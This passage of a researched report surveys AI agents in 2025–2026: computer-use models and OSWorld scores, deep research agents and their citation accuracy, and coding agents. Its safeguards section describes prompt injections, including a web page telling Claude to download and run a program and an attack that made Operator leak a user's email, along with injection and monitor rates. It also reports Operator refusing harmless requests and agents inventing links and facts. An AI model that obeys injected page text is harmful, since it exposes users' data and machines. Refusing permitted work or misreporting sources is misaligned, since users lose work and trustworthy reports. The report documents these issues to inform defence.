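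Devin 2.0, released that month, was built around this way of working. TBPN Digest's *Cognition's Scott Wu launches agent-native IDE for Devon* (2025) describes a programming environment for delegating several tasks in parallel. Two months later, TBPN Digest's *Cognition's Walden Yan on building Devin* (2025) reported that Cognition's own engineers handled three or four tasks at once this way. Cognition still didn't tell users which model they were using. AI Agent Index's *Devin* lists the models as "variable", with o1 among them. Stripe's *Cognition CEO Scott Wu on the evolution of AI coding agents* notes that Cognition later bought Windsurf, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent.

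Cognition now describes Devin more modestly than it did at launch. Metodo Viral's *AI and programming* reports that Wu places it between a junior and a mid-level engineer, depending on the task. AI Directory's *Cognition Scott Wu AI coding agents shouldn't replace humans*, which relays Wu's TechCrunch interview, adds that Devin writes much of Cognition's code.

There is little independent evidence from 2026. For *I Gave Devin 10 Real Tasks. It Completed 3*, West (2026) spent two weeks giving Devin tasks he would otherwise have assigned to a junior developer. His result looks slightly better than those of the earlier trials, but the samples are too small and the tasks too different to show a trend. By then Devin cost the same as a subscription to Claude Code, one of several coding agents that had become its direct competitors.

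## How did models come to operate a computer screen?

Models could operate a screen once developers had trained them to give the exact position of a button in a screenshot and to notice when a click had gone wrong. The first products were unreliable. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Anthropic's Claude completed 14.9% of tasks in October 2024 and the model behind OpenAI's Operator completed 38.1% in January 2025, while people completed about 72%. By August 2026, the best models had scored above that human figure on a corrected version of OSWorld. On a newer benchmark with much longer tasks, the best model tested in June 2026 completed about one in five.

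### From screenshot to click

A program can normally operate another program only through a programming interface (API), a set of commands that the other program's developer provides. Much software has no API, or has one that covers only some functions. But people use nearly all of it through a screen, so an agent that can look at the screen, move a mouse and type can use it too, without the developer's help. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* contrasts this approach with earlier practice, in which developers built special tools to suit the model.

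Suppose a user asks an agent to darken a photo. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the request. The model works out in intermediate text that a photo editor is open and that the brightness setting is probably in the "Colors" menu. It then requests a click at (412, 38), meaning 412 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 38 from the top. The harness moves the pointer there, clicks and takes a new screenshot. The model uses that image to tell whether the menu opened and to pick the next click. The cycle continues until the model judges that the photo is dark enough or that it needs the user.

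Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, called coordinates the most important new feature of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because previous Anthropic and OpenAI models couldn't reliably give the coordinates of a point to click on a screenshot. Anthropic trained Claude to count the pixels between the cursor and its target, using only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and no internet access. Anthropic's researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software, and they also saw the model retry tasks after it hit an obstacle.

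For Operator, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o that it called Computer-Using Agent. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes two kinds of training. Supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples, taught the agent to read a screen and click accurately. Some of the examples were demonstrations by human trainers. Reinforcement learning then improved the agent's ability to reason, correct errors and handle unexpected events. OpenAI doesn't report how much each kind of training contributed.

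### Why it is slow and error-prone

A person can see a menu open while still moving the mouse, but an agent has to take a screenshot, send it to the model and wait for a reply before it can act again. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduces a successor to the OSWorld benchmark, reports that agents averaged about 30 steps on the original tasks, which typically take a person about two minutes.

The agent also sees nothing between screenshots. Anthropic compares Claude's view to a flipbook and warns that Claude can miss brief notifications. Anthropic's early developer guide, *Computer use (beta)*, adds that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking. The guide suggests telling the model to take a screenshot after each step and evaluate the result, which adds time to an already slow process.

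Some clicks miss because the screenshot has been resized. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* explains that the company's API shrinks large screenshots before the model sees them. For the Claude 4.6 models, the limits are 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. A 1,920 by 1,080 screenshot therefore shrinks by about a quarter in each direction, and a button 1,600 pixels from the left edge appears about 1,190 pixels from it. If the harness applies the model's coordinates to the full-size screen, the click lands about 400 pixels too far left. Developers can avoid this by shrinking the screenshot themselves and converting the coordinates back to full size.

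Reading text from an image causes other mistakes. In one of OpenAI's tests, Operator had to find a DNA sequence in a public database and report its first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but never gave the sequence correctly. It had similar trouble with access keys and other random-looking strings, because it almost always read them off the screen instead of copying and pasting. When it edited code in an ordinary text editor, it often made a small mistake and then repeatedly failed to fix it.

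The same tests give a rough measure of how much harder a screen can be for a model to use than typed commands. GPT-4o created a Bitcoin wallet in 86% of attempts, but Operator's model, which OpenAI built on GPT-4o, did so in only 10%. OpenAI attributes the difference to the visual input and the cursor. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI adapted the tasks to a desktop for Operator, but the gap suggests that a model should use typed commands where it can.

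Newer products let models operate a computer screen. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation for a version from August 2026 describes 17 screen, mouse and keyboard tools. Claude often requests several actions in one turn, which saves some waiting. Anthropic says Claude typically has a text editor and a command shell as well.

### Developer tools and hosted browsers

The four early products differed mainly in who supplied the computer. With Claude computer use, the developer supplied it and ran the software that carried out Claude's commands. Anthropic provided a demonstration package with a ready-made Linux desktop, which Willison ran on launch day. His first request, to open his website and search for pelicans, worked immediately. Claude also compiled a program and installed missing software, but it filled in a Sudoku puzzle with wrong numbers.

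This arrangement suited companies that wanted to build computer use into their own products. Replit, which makes programming tools, used it to check apps while its agent was building them, according to Anthropic. In 2026 the developer's software still ran every action, but requests no longer needed a beta label.

Google's Project Mariner and OpenAI's Operator worked in a web browser. OpenAI ran Operator's browser on its own computers, so subscribers only had to type a request. They could watch the browser, take control at any point or start several tasks at once. Working in a browser let the agents use shops, email and booking sites, but not programs installed on the user's computer.

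OpenAI also released the model behind Operator to selected developers through its API on 11 March 2025, and warned that it was less reliable outside a browser. Before Operator became part of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, but left the older model in the API.

Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, provisionally dated to October 2025, combined the two approaches, because developers could use it to build their own browser agents.

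### OSWorld and the first scores

*OSWorld* (2024) contains 369 tasks in real web and desktop applications, and some tasks span several programs. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains how a task runs. A virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, starts from a saved state with particular files and windows open. The agent receives an instruction and acts until the task is complete, a program crashes or the agent reaches a step limit. A script then checks the machine's final state to determine whether the agent succeeded.

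The number of steps matters, so the table gives each limit.

| System | Step limit | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Previous best from screenshots alone | None given; 15 was standard | 7.8% |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 15 | 14.9% |
| The same model with a revised prompt | 50 | 22.0% |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, January 2025 | 200 by default | 38.1% |
| People | Not applicable | 72.4% |

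The 7.8% comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, and *Claude Controls Computers* identifies the system with that score as Cradle. Six months earlier, *OSWorld* had reported a higher best score of 12.24% because it counted every type of input, including text descriptions of the buttons and fields on the screen. Claude's lead over the best published agents of any kind was therefore smaller than it appears in the table.

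According to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, Claude's score on office programs rose from 7.7% to 17.9% with more steps and the new prompt. On tasks that span several programs, it rose only from 7.9% to 10.9%, compared with 73% for people. Anthropic changed the prompt and the step limit together, so the results don't show how much the extra steps helped.

OpenAI's higher score also reflects differences in the test. Its model could take four times as many steps as Claude could in the longer of Claude's tests. According to OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025), the company also moved the dock (the bar of program icons) to the right side of the screen, which slightly improved performance, and gave the model general tips, such as to copy and paste text when it might make typing errors.

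In July 2025 XLANG Lab, the research group that maintains OSWorld, made the comparison somewhat fairer by rerunning several models on a repaired version of the benchmark. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the results. OpenAI's first model scored 26.0% with 15 steps, 31.3% with 50 and 30.5% with 100, so it was probably well ahead of the October 2024 Claude even with few steps. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after Operator, scored 27.1% with 15 steps and 35.8% with 50, so OpenAI's lead in this skill lasted about a month at most.

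### Browser benchmarks and OpenAI's own trials

OpenAI also tested its model on two browser benchmarks, WebArena and WebVoyager. WebArena uses researcher-hosted copies of websites, such as a shop and a forum, while WebVoyager uses live sites such as Amazon and Google Maps. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) compares the model with earlier systems that also used only the screen, mouse and keyboard, and with agents designed specifically for browsers.

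| Benchmark | OpenAI's model | Previous best using the screen | Best browser-specific agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 58.1% | 36.2% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager | 87.0% | 56.0% | 87.0% | — |

OpenAI described both results as state of the art, but on WebVoyager its model only matched the best browser-specific agent. It may even have trailed Project Mariner, which scored up to 90.5% according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator and Computer-Using Agent bring autonomous AI agents closer to reality*. Such small differences mean little on this benchmark because the live websites it uses change. OpenAI removed 35 tasks that no longer worked, while earlier teams had removed different ones, and it used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

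On WebArena, OpenAI gave its model tips for each website, such as which menu contained the sales reports. Operator users wouldn't normally write such instructions, so the model's 58.1% score probably overstates how well it would do on an unfamiliar site. Still, the model matched specialised browser agents while using an interface that also works on desktop programs.

OpenAI's trials of Operator itself show more clearly what a subscriber could expect. It ran each request ten times.

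| Request | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Create a shopping list in Todoist, a to-do app | 10 |
| Make a Spotify playlist of popular 1990s songs | 10 |
| Summarise the differences between three bears on Britannica and save the links | 10 |
| Find a deal on a particular drink at Target, a US retailer | 9 |
| Find a London concert hall, with a detailed prompt | 8 |
| Enter and format text in an online HTML editor | 4 |
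| Find a London concert hall, with a vaguer prompt | 3 |
| Find a townhouse in Seattle on Redfin, a property site | 3 |

Operator was reliable on tasks that repeated one simple action, such as adding items to a list. The Redfin search was harder because the house had to meet several conditions, including price, size, number of rooms and energy efficiency. OpenAI says only that reliability varies between websites. It attributes the trouble with the HTML editor to imprecise text editing and to a layout that was rare in the model's training.

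The wording of the concert-hall request may have made a large difference. Both prompts asked for a hall for 150 people at under £90 an hour, with parking and wheelchair access. The detailed one also gave an end time for the booking and told Operator to check the site's filters. With the detailed prompt, Operator succeeded eight times out of ten, up from three. With so few attempts, a difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive. The detailed prompt also requires the user to do part of the work by learning where the filters are.

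OpenAI picked these requests to illustrate strengths and weaknesses, so their average isn't an estimate of Operator's overall success rate.

### Results in 2026

OSWorld's scores were hard to compare partly because the benchmark had many faults. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of about ten people fixed some 300 of them. Some websites had started to block automated visitors, and one had removed the export function that a task needed. Other tasks were ambiguous, or their scoring rejected correct solutions that nobody had anticipated. The team also began to run submitted agents itself so that all of them were tested under the same conditions.

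The best system in July 2025 scored 60.76%, but it could also write code. The next table covers only models that act through the screen.

| Model | Date of result | Step limit | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first computer-use model | July 2025 | 50 | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | 50 | 43.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 100 | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | 100 | 72.1% |
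| Holo3, from the start-up H Company | April 2026 | 100 | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 100 | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 100 | 86.0% |

The highest score of any kind in Yutori's 7 August 2026 copy of the results is 90.2%, from a system that also writes code.

Better models drove most of this progress, and the step limit explains only a small part. With just 15 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9%, well above what OpenAI's first model achieved with 100. Help with clicking can also raise a model's score considerably. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model without special training in computer use, scored 23.0% alone with 100 steps. When researchers paired it with Jedi-7B, a smaller model trained to locate items on a screen, the two scored 51.0% together. This fits *OSWorld*'s original diagnosis that models failed mainly because they couldn't find the right place to click and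 didn't know how the software worked.

Models have passed the human score of about 72%, but this doesn't mean they use computers better than people. The human score comes from XLANG Lab's original study, before the benchmark was repaired. Some of the old tasks counted correct solutions as wrong, so people might also score higher on the repaired version. The tasks are also short and rarely involve more than one or two programs.

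*OSWorld 2.0* tests agents on 108 tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expenses claim on an outdated company website. It has to follow instructions in a PDF, read messy receipts, check the orders against email and bank records, and find an employee detail in an earlier report. A new email arrives during the task and changes what the agent should do. The records contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask a simulated user, who answers from a fixed set of facts.

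Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and *OSWorld 2.0* reports two scores. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, gives the formulas. If *sᵢ* is the share of the available points that an agent earns on task *i*, and there are *N* tasks, then:

- Partial credit = 100 × (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *N*
- Full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with *sᵢ* = 1) / *N*

An agent that earned 90% of the points on every task would score 90% on partial credit and 0% on full completion. This difference matters to users because an expenses claim with one wrong amount may be useless.

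Claude Opus 4.8 did best in June 2026, fully completing 20.6% of tasks and scoring 54.8% with partial credit, on its highest reasoning setting and with a limit of 500 steps. The same model had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 levelled off at about 13% full completion but used less than a fifth as many tokens. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Opus 5, so 20.6% was the best result in June but may no longer be the best. Some later scores, such as those in *RSIAgent*, are not directly comparable because they cover only the 82 tasks that work offline.

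Agents had largely learned to operate a screen, and *OSWorld 2.0* attributes few of their failures to clicking or coding. They failed because they lost track of the user's conditions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, or finished without checking their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. On the longest tasks, full completion fell almost to zero even though partial credit stayed high.

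### Safeguards and prompt injection

An agent that operates a computer can send an email or spend money by mistake. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI tested Operator's model on 100 requests like those it expected users to make and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could easily reverse eight of them. The other five included an email to the wrong person, a wrong food order and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

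OpenAI's main safeguard against mistakes was to have the model request confirmation from the user before any significant action. On 607 test tasks, the model did so in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. But it did not measure how carefully people read the requests, and confirmations do not protect a user who approves every one.

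Two other safeguards reduced the risk but depended on the user's presence, which made delegating a task less useful. When the user took over the browser to enter a password or payment details, Operator took no screenshots. On email and other sensitive sites, a "watch mode" paused the task if the user became inactive or left the page.

Operator also refused some requests entirely, such as stock trades, and was often too cautious. On a standard test that includes harmless requests, it avoided unnecessary refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had deliberately made the first version especially cautious.

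These safeguards assume that the danger comes from a mistake or from the user. In a prompt injection, it comes from a third party, who places text in a web page or email to make the agent follow their instructions instead of the user's. Screen control increases this risk because the model has to read whatever appears on the screen, and nothing in a screenshot reliably separates information from instructions. Willison describes an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated soon after Claude computer use launched, in which a web page simply asked the agent to download and launch a program.

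OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injections that had worked against earlier versions of its model. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded 62% of the time. Instructions to the model reduced this to 47%, and further training reduced it to 23%. OpenAI judged that only one of the remaining cases was truly concerning. Because OpenAI chose attacks that had already worked, the 23% doesn't measure how often an ordinary web page would fool Operator.

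Operator's monitor, the second model that could pause a task, caught 76 of 77 attempts from OpenAI's security tests and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. That is about one false alarm per 300 screens. If false alarms occurred at random, more than a quarter of tasks with 100 screens would have at least one. OpenAI had responded quickly when its testers found new attacks, raising the detection rate from 79% to 99% in a single day, but the monitor had missed about a fifth of the attacks before OpenAI knew about them.

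In February 2025, Willison (2025) described an outside test in which an attack made Operator open a website where the user was already logged in, find the user's private email address and leak it. He was particularly worried that Operator kept users logged in between sessions by default.

Anthropic left more of the protection to developers, since they controlled the computer. It trained Claude to resist prompt injections, and recommended running it in a separate virtual machine, restricting it to necessary websites, keeping sensitive data away from it and having a person supervise sensitive tasks. OpenAI gave similar advice when it released Operator's model to developers. Outside a hosted browser, a successful attack could reach the files and programs on the user's own computer. Anthropic argued that releasing computer use early was safer than waiting, because developers could learn to handle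 such problems before models became capable of more serious harm.

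## What made deep research agents possible?

Deep research agents became possible once a model could use each page it read to decide what to look for next, and keep this up over many steps. Google and OpenAI trained models specially for this work, but that training explains only part of the agents' performance. Within two days of OpenAI's launch, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, put OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning model o1 into an open-source harness. This system scored 55% on the GAIA benchmark, compared with 67% for OpenAI's product. The agents' reports were hard to trust. In a 2026 test of 11 commercial models, the cited pages supported between 39% and 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

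### From question to report

Deep research agents suit questions for which nobody can list the right searches in advance. OpenAI illustrated this at launch with a question from the GAIA benchmark. The agent had to identify the nano-compound studied in a 2012 conference paper in *Scientific Reports*, and the only other clue was that the paper doesn't mention plasmons (waves of electrons in a metal). The agent searched for nanoparticle papers, tried the journal's filters and found a paper on "plasmonic crystals". That paper couldn't be the answer, but the agent connected it to a European materials conference and began looking for other papers from the same meeting. OpenAI hid the rest of the run to avoid revealing the benchmark's answer.

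The user receives a report with links to its sources after 5 to 30 minutes. The agent can also read files that the user attaches and write Python code for calculations, such as Sweden's share of the gold medals at the 2012 Olympics. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the code runs in a sandbox without internet access. A sidebar shows the agent's progress, with a summary of its reasoning written by a second model, o3-mini, instead of the reasoning itself.

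Google's Deep Research took about five minutes and began by showing the user a plan, which the user could revise or approve.

### Google's stages and OpenAI's end-to-end training

Google's product leads explained in Latent Space's *The Inventors of Deep Research* (2025) why the agent shows users a research plan before it starts. Someone who types "tell me about batteries" might want the latest inventions or the details of one battery chemistry, and spending five minutes on the wrong one would be wasteful. Google showed a plan instead of only asking follow-up questions because people new to a subject often don't know what to ask for. In early tests nobody edited the plan, so Google added an edit button, but most users still pressed start without editing.

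Once the user approves the plan, the model decides which parts it can research at the same time. It has two tools, one for searching and one for reading a page in more depth. In one of the team's examples, a user asks how milk and meat regulations differ between the US and Europe. If a search turns up the additives the EU allows, the model can then check whether the US regulator allows the same ones. When it judges that it has enough information, it looks for contradictions between sources, outlines the report, writes a draft, and then criticises and revises it.

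Longer runs created two engineering problems. The first was that one failed model call could force the whole job to restart. Google's *Gemini Deep Research* describes a task manager that prevents this by saving progress. The second was the amount of text, since the agent may read hundreds of pages in a session. Google handled this with Gemini's million-token context window and a retrieval system that looks up stored passages when the model needs them.

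Gemini Deep Research's leads confirmed to Latent Space that Google had trained a special version of 1.5 Pro to plan and research reliably, though the name in Gemini's menu, "Gemini 1.5 Pro with Deep Research", suggests an existing model in a new harness. The special training helps explain why the product launched with 1.5 Pro on the day Google announced Gemini 2.0, since Google couldn't simply swap in the newer model.

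OpenAI trained a version of o3 end to end, grading the outcome of whole research tasks and letting the model learn its own sequence of steps. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, Josh Tobin, one of Deep Research's leads, contrasts this with agents he had built at a start-up. There, programmers fixed the overall order of steps and a language model made decisions at certain points. Such agents were quick to prototype, but the programmers couldn't anticipate every situation, and nobody had trained the models to make those decisions. His colleague Isa Fulford still recommends a fixed workflow for predictable tasks.

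The two designs overlap, because Google's model also chose its own searches within the research stage. The products ran on different models, so comparing the quality of their reports wouldn't show which design was better.

### How OpenAI graded research

Unlike a program, a research report has no automated tests to supply scores for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's system card describes two kinds of training task that could be scored without them. Some had a known answer, like the GAIA question about the nano-compound. Others were more open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. For a request to compare ten national markets, a rubric might award points for covering every country and giving recent figures. A separate model reasoned in text before grading each response against the answer or the rubric.

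This method lets a developer train on tasks that have no single right answer, but it makes what the grader fails to check important. Tobin says that in machine learning "you get what you optimize for". A grader that checks only whether a report covers the right points could reward a sentence whose link doesn't support it. OpenAI's account of the training doesn't mention checking citations against the cited pages.

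It is also unclear how much the browsing training added to o3. Fulford told Sequoia Capital that much of the product's analytical ability came from the underlying model, but gave no figure.

OpenAI also trained the agent to resist prompt injections, because it reads many pages written by strangers. Before these protections, attacks hidden in text succeeded up to 4% of the time in OpenAI's tests, and attacks that included images up to 18.5%. Afterwards, no type of attack succeeded more than 2.6% of the time. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than the ones it tested.

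### What the launch scores measured

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects, from rocket science to classics. OpenAI published these scores, among others:

| Model | Tools | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 3.3% |
| o1 | None | 9.1% |
| o3-mini, high setting, text questions only | None | 13.0% |
| Deep research | Browsing and Python | 26.6% |

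Deep research scored 17.5 points higher than o1, nearly tripling its score, but it could look up obscure facts and run calculations, while o1 had to rely on what it had learned in training. Deep research also had a newer underlying model and special training. The launch results don't separate the effects of these three differences, so the gain can't be attributed to better reasoning alone.

The comparison is fairer on GAIA, because every serious competitor also had tools. GAIA's hardest questions require long chains of lookups. To answer one of them, an agent must identify an ocean liner from its later use in a film, then find which fruits in a certain painting were on the liner's October 1949 breakfast menu.

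| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best | 67.92% | 67.44% | 42.31% | 63.64% |
| Deep research, one attempt | 74.29% | 69.06% | 47.6% | 67.36% |
| Deep research, consensus of 64 attempts | 78.66% | 73.21% | 58.03% | 72.57% |

For the consensus score, the agent answers each question 64 times and submits its most common answer. This helps when its wrong answers vary. An agent that is right in 40% of its attempts and wrong in a different way each time will almost always get the right answer by consensus. Extra attempts don't help if it keeps making the same mistake. A subscriber gets one attempt per query, so the single-attempt score of 67.36% is a better guide to the product's accuracy.

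Even the GAIA result needs some caution, because OpenAI found that the benchmark's answers had leaked widely online, where a browsing agent could come across them. OpenAI blocked several sites but can't be certain it found every copy.

The agent failed most of the expert-level tasks in OpenAI's own test, judging by pass-rate charts whose scales end at 20% or 25%. It did better when OpenAI allowed it more tool calls. Tasks with a higher estimated economic value were harder for it, and this value predicted difficulty better than the number of hours a person would need.

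### Hugging Face's reproduction

Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) is a useful test of how much OpenAI's result depended on its specially trained model. The team gave itself 24 hours to build an open version. It combined its own small agent library with a text-only web browser and a file reader, both from Microsoft's open agent Magentic-One. For the model, it used o1, which OpenAI hadn't trained specifically for web research.

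| System | GAIA validation questions |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face's agent, with actions in JSON | 33% |
| Magentic-One, previous best open harness | About 46% |
| Hugging Face's agent, with actions in code | 55.15% |
| OpenAI's deep research | 67.36% |

JSON is a structured text format in which an agent typically requests one action at a time. When the model writes code instead, it can run several searches in one step and store the results. This change alone raised the score by 22 points, almost twice the remaining gap to OpenAI's score. Part of that gap probably comes from the browser, since Hugging Face's couldn't process images or operate pages as Operator could. The rest could be due to o3, the browsing training or both, but their effects can't be separated using this experiment.

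So on short factual questions, a general reasoning model in a good harness already came close to the performance of a deep research agent. Hugging Face also described its agent as the best single-attempt entry submitted to GAIA, which suggests that the previous best score of 63.64% used several attempts per question. If so, OpenAI's single-attempt lead was larger than it looked.

The reproduction was much weaker as a product. People who tried the public demo reported waiting about an hour before the agent crashed because it had collected too much text. One run reached 419,624 tokens, more than three times what the model could accept. Google's larger context window and retrieval system addressed this problem. GAIA grades only a short final answer, so the reproduction's score does not measure whether it could write a reliable report.

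### Can readers trust the citations?

OpenAI warned at launch that deep research could invent facts, had trouble telling authoritative sources from rumours and often failed to convey uncertainty. Its results on a test for stereotyping, reported in the system card, may reflect the last problem. On questions that couldn't be answered from the information given, where the right response was "unknown", deep research scored 63%, compared with 97% for GPT-4o. The browsing training may not be the cause, because o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model, also scored 63%.

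Broken links are the easiest fault to measure. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in existing answers to 100 research requests in English and Chinese. When a link didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no old copy, they counted the address as invented.

| System | Links per request | Not working | Counted as invented |
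|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 41.2 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113.1 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Eight chat models with search, combined | 3.0 to 24.3 | 6.8% | 4.8% |

That amounts to about 15 apparently invented links in a typical Gemini report and one or two in OpenAI's. Some of these links may have been real, since the archive doesn't hold every page. Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent links more often than ordinary models with search. But this finding is mainly about Gemini, which supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent did better than the combined chat models. Gemini also had one of the highest scores for report quality on the same requests, so a well-rated report can still contain many bad links.

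Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited. According to the system card, OpenAI doesn't let the agent construct its own web addresses, to prevent a malicious page from making it leak a user's data inside an address. This may indirectly support their suggestion, but the rule covers browsing, not the text of the report.

Developers can largely fix broken links by giving models a tool that checks them. When Rao and colleagues gave three chat models such a tool, the share of broken links fell from 4.9–16.0% to below 1%.

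A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. *ReportBench* (2025), which tests agents on writing academic surveys, includes an example from OpenAI's deep research. The agent made a claim about a researcher named Kulkarni, who had published on the subject, but the report's references didn't include the relevant paper, so a reader who followed the citation wouldn't find the evidence.

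Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how often this happens. They work at the consulting firm PwC, and they ran 14 models in their own research agent. The requests came from DeepResearch Bench, the same collection that Rao and colleagues used, and from BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online. A program matched each claim with its citation and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. These are four of the results:

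| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks on a few links to see whether they look reasonable will therefore miss most of the errors.

The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant the citation to support. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. Both choices lower the scores. The paper mentions 130 requests, but every model's rate of completed reports is a multiple of one in thirty, so each model may have handled only 30. The agent was PwC's own, so the results don't directly measure ChatGPT or Gemini.

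Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls the agent could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI found that more browsing raised the pass rate, but the two tests measure different things. An agent that reads more pages is more likely to find the answer, but it also has more material to mix up when it writes. Onweller and colleagues suspect that this kind of overload caused the decline, because the links stayed good and relevant at every limit.

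Errors can also arise before the final write-up. *Who is the Agent to Blame* (2026) traces citation errors in systems where several agents search and pass their findings to an orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others. In the two systems with stronger models, agents earlier in the chain typically failed by inventing information, and the orchestrator by citing the wrong source for a claim. The system with a smaller model invented information at every stage.

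### How the products have changed

Google's and OpenAI's products have since become more alike. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI began letting users edit a research plan before the agent starts, as Google had done from the beginning, according to OpenAI's *Updates to deep research* (2026). Google put more weight on the kind of training that OpenAI had used. According to Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, it trained a later version of its agent, based on Gemini 3 Pro, with more reinforcement learning on multi-step searches. Google also let developers use this agent in their own software.

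Both companies extended the search beyond the public web. Google's agent can read a user's Gmail, Drive and Chat if the user allows it, and OpenAI's can draw on connected apps. A report based on private files is harder for an outsider to check.

General models have also taken over some of the work of specialised ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reports that OpenAI replaced the o3 and o4-mini models behind Deep Research with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) presents as a model for professional work in general. OpenAI may still have trained it further for research. Google had earlier switched its own Deep Research from Gemini 1.5 Pro to a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. According to Google, the new model improved the reports and was efficient enough to offer Deep Research to far more users.

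Special training still matters for small models. The Chinese technology company Alibaba released an open research model, Tongyi DeepResearch. Its developers say it is faster and cheaper than comparable agents, according to McConnon's *Deep research on a dime*. In November 2025 the research institute Ai2 updated an open agent with only 8 billion parameters and published the training method. According to Ai2's *DR Tulu*, the agent matches or beats Gemini 3 Pro and Tongyi DeepResearch on the main benchmarks Ai2 used.

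## Why did coding agents move into the terminal and the cloud in 2025?

In the terminal, an agent could use a programmer's own files, commands and tests. In the cloud, it could work on a separate copy of the project, so a programmer could hand over several tasks at once and review the results later. Both designs depended on models that could run a test, read the failure and try a different fix. In May 2026, one engineer used Claude Code to port a program of more than 500,000 lines to another programming language in 11 days. It is less certain that such agents speed up ordinary programming. In a trial in early 2025, AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower. Newer data suggest a speedup but don't establish its size.

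### One bug in two designs

Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI run in a terminal, where programmers type commands, and edit files on the programmer's own machine. Google's Jules and the cloud version of Codex work on a copy of the project in a sandbox and return proposed changes.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a small, real bug that either kind of agent could take on. A function meant to split text into sentences turns "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!" and two more "sentences", each a single exclamation mark.

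With Claude Code, the programmer opens a terminal in the project's folder, starts the agent and describes the bug. The model searches the folder for the function, reads it and writes a test that checks whether "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" comes back as one sentence. The harness runs the test on the programmer's machine, and it fails as expected. The model edits the function, reruns the test and then runs the project's older tests to check that the edit broke nothing else. The programmer can follow along and interrupt, for example to mention that "?!" needs the same treatment. When the agent finishes, the corrected code is in the programmer's files. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can also commit the change (record it in the project's history) and push it to GitHub.

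With the cloud version of Codex, the programmer types the same description into ChatGPT and clicks "Code". OpenAI's system creates a sandbox for the task and loads a copy of the project into it. A setup script can download other software the project needs, but at launch the agent itself worked without a network connection (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex*). The model searches, edits and tests much as it would in the terminal, then commits the change inside the sandbox and returns a summary with links to the test output. OpenAI said this typically took 1 to 30 minutes. The programmer reads the changed lines and then asks for a revision, opens a pull request or copies the change to their own machine.

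| | Terminal agent | Cloud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Files it changes | The programmer's own | A copy |
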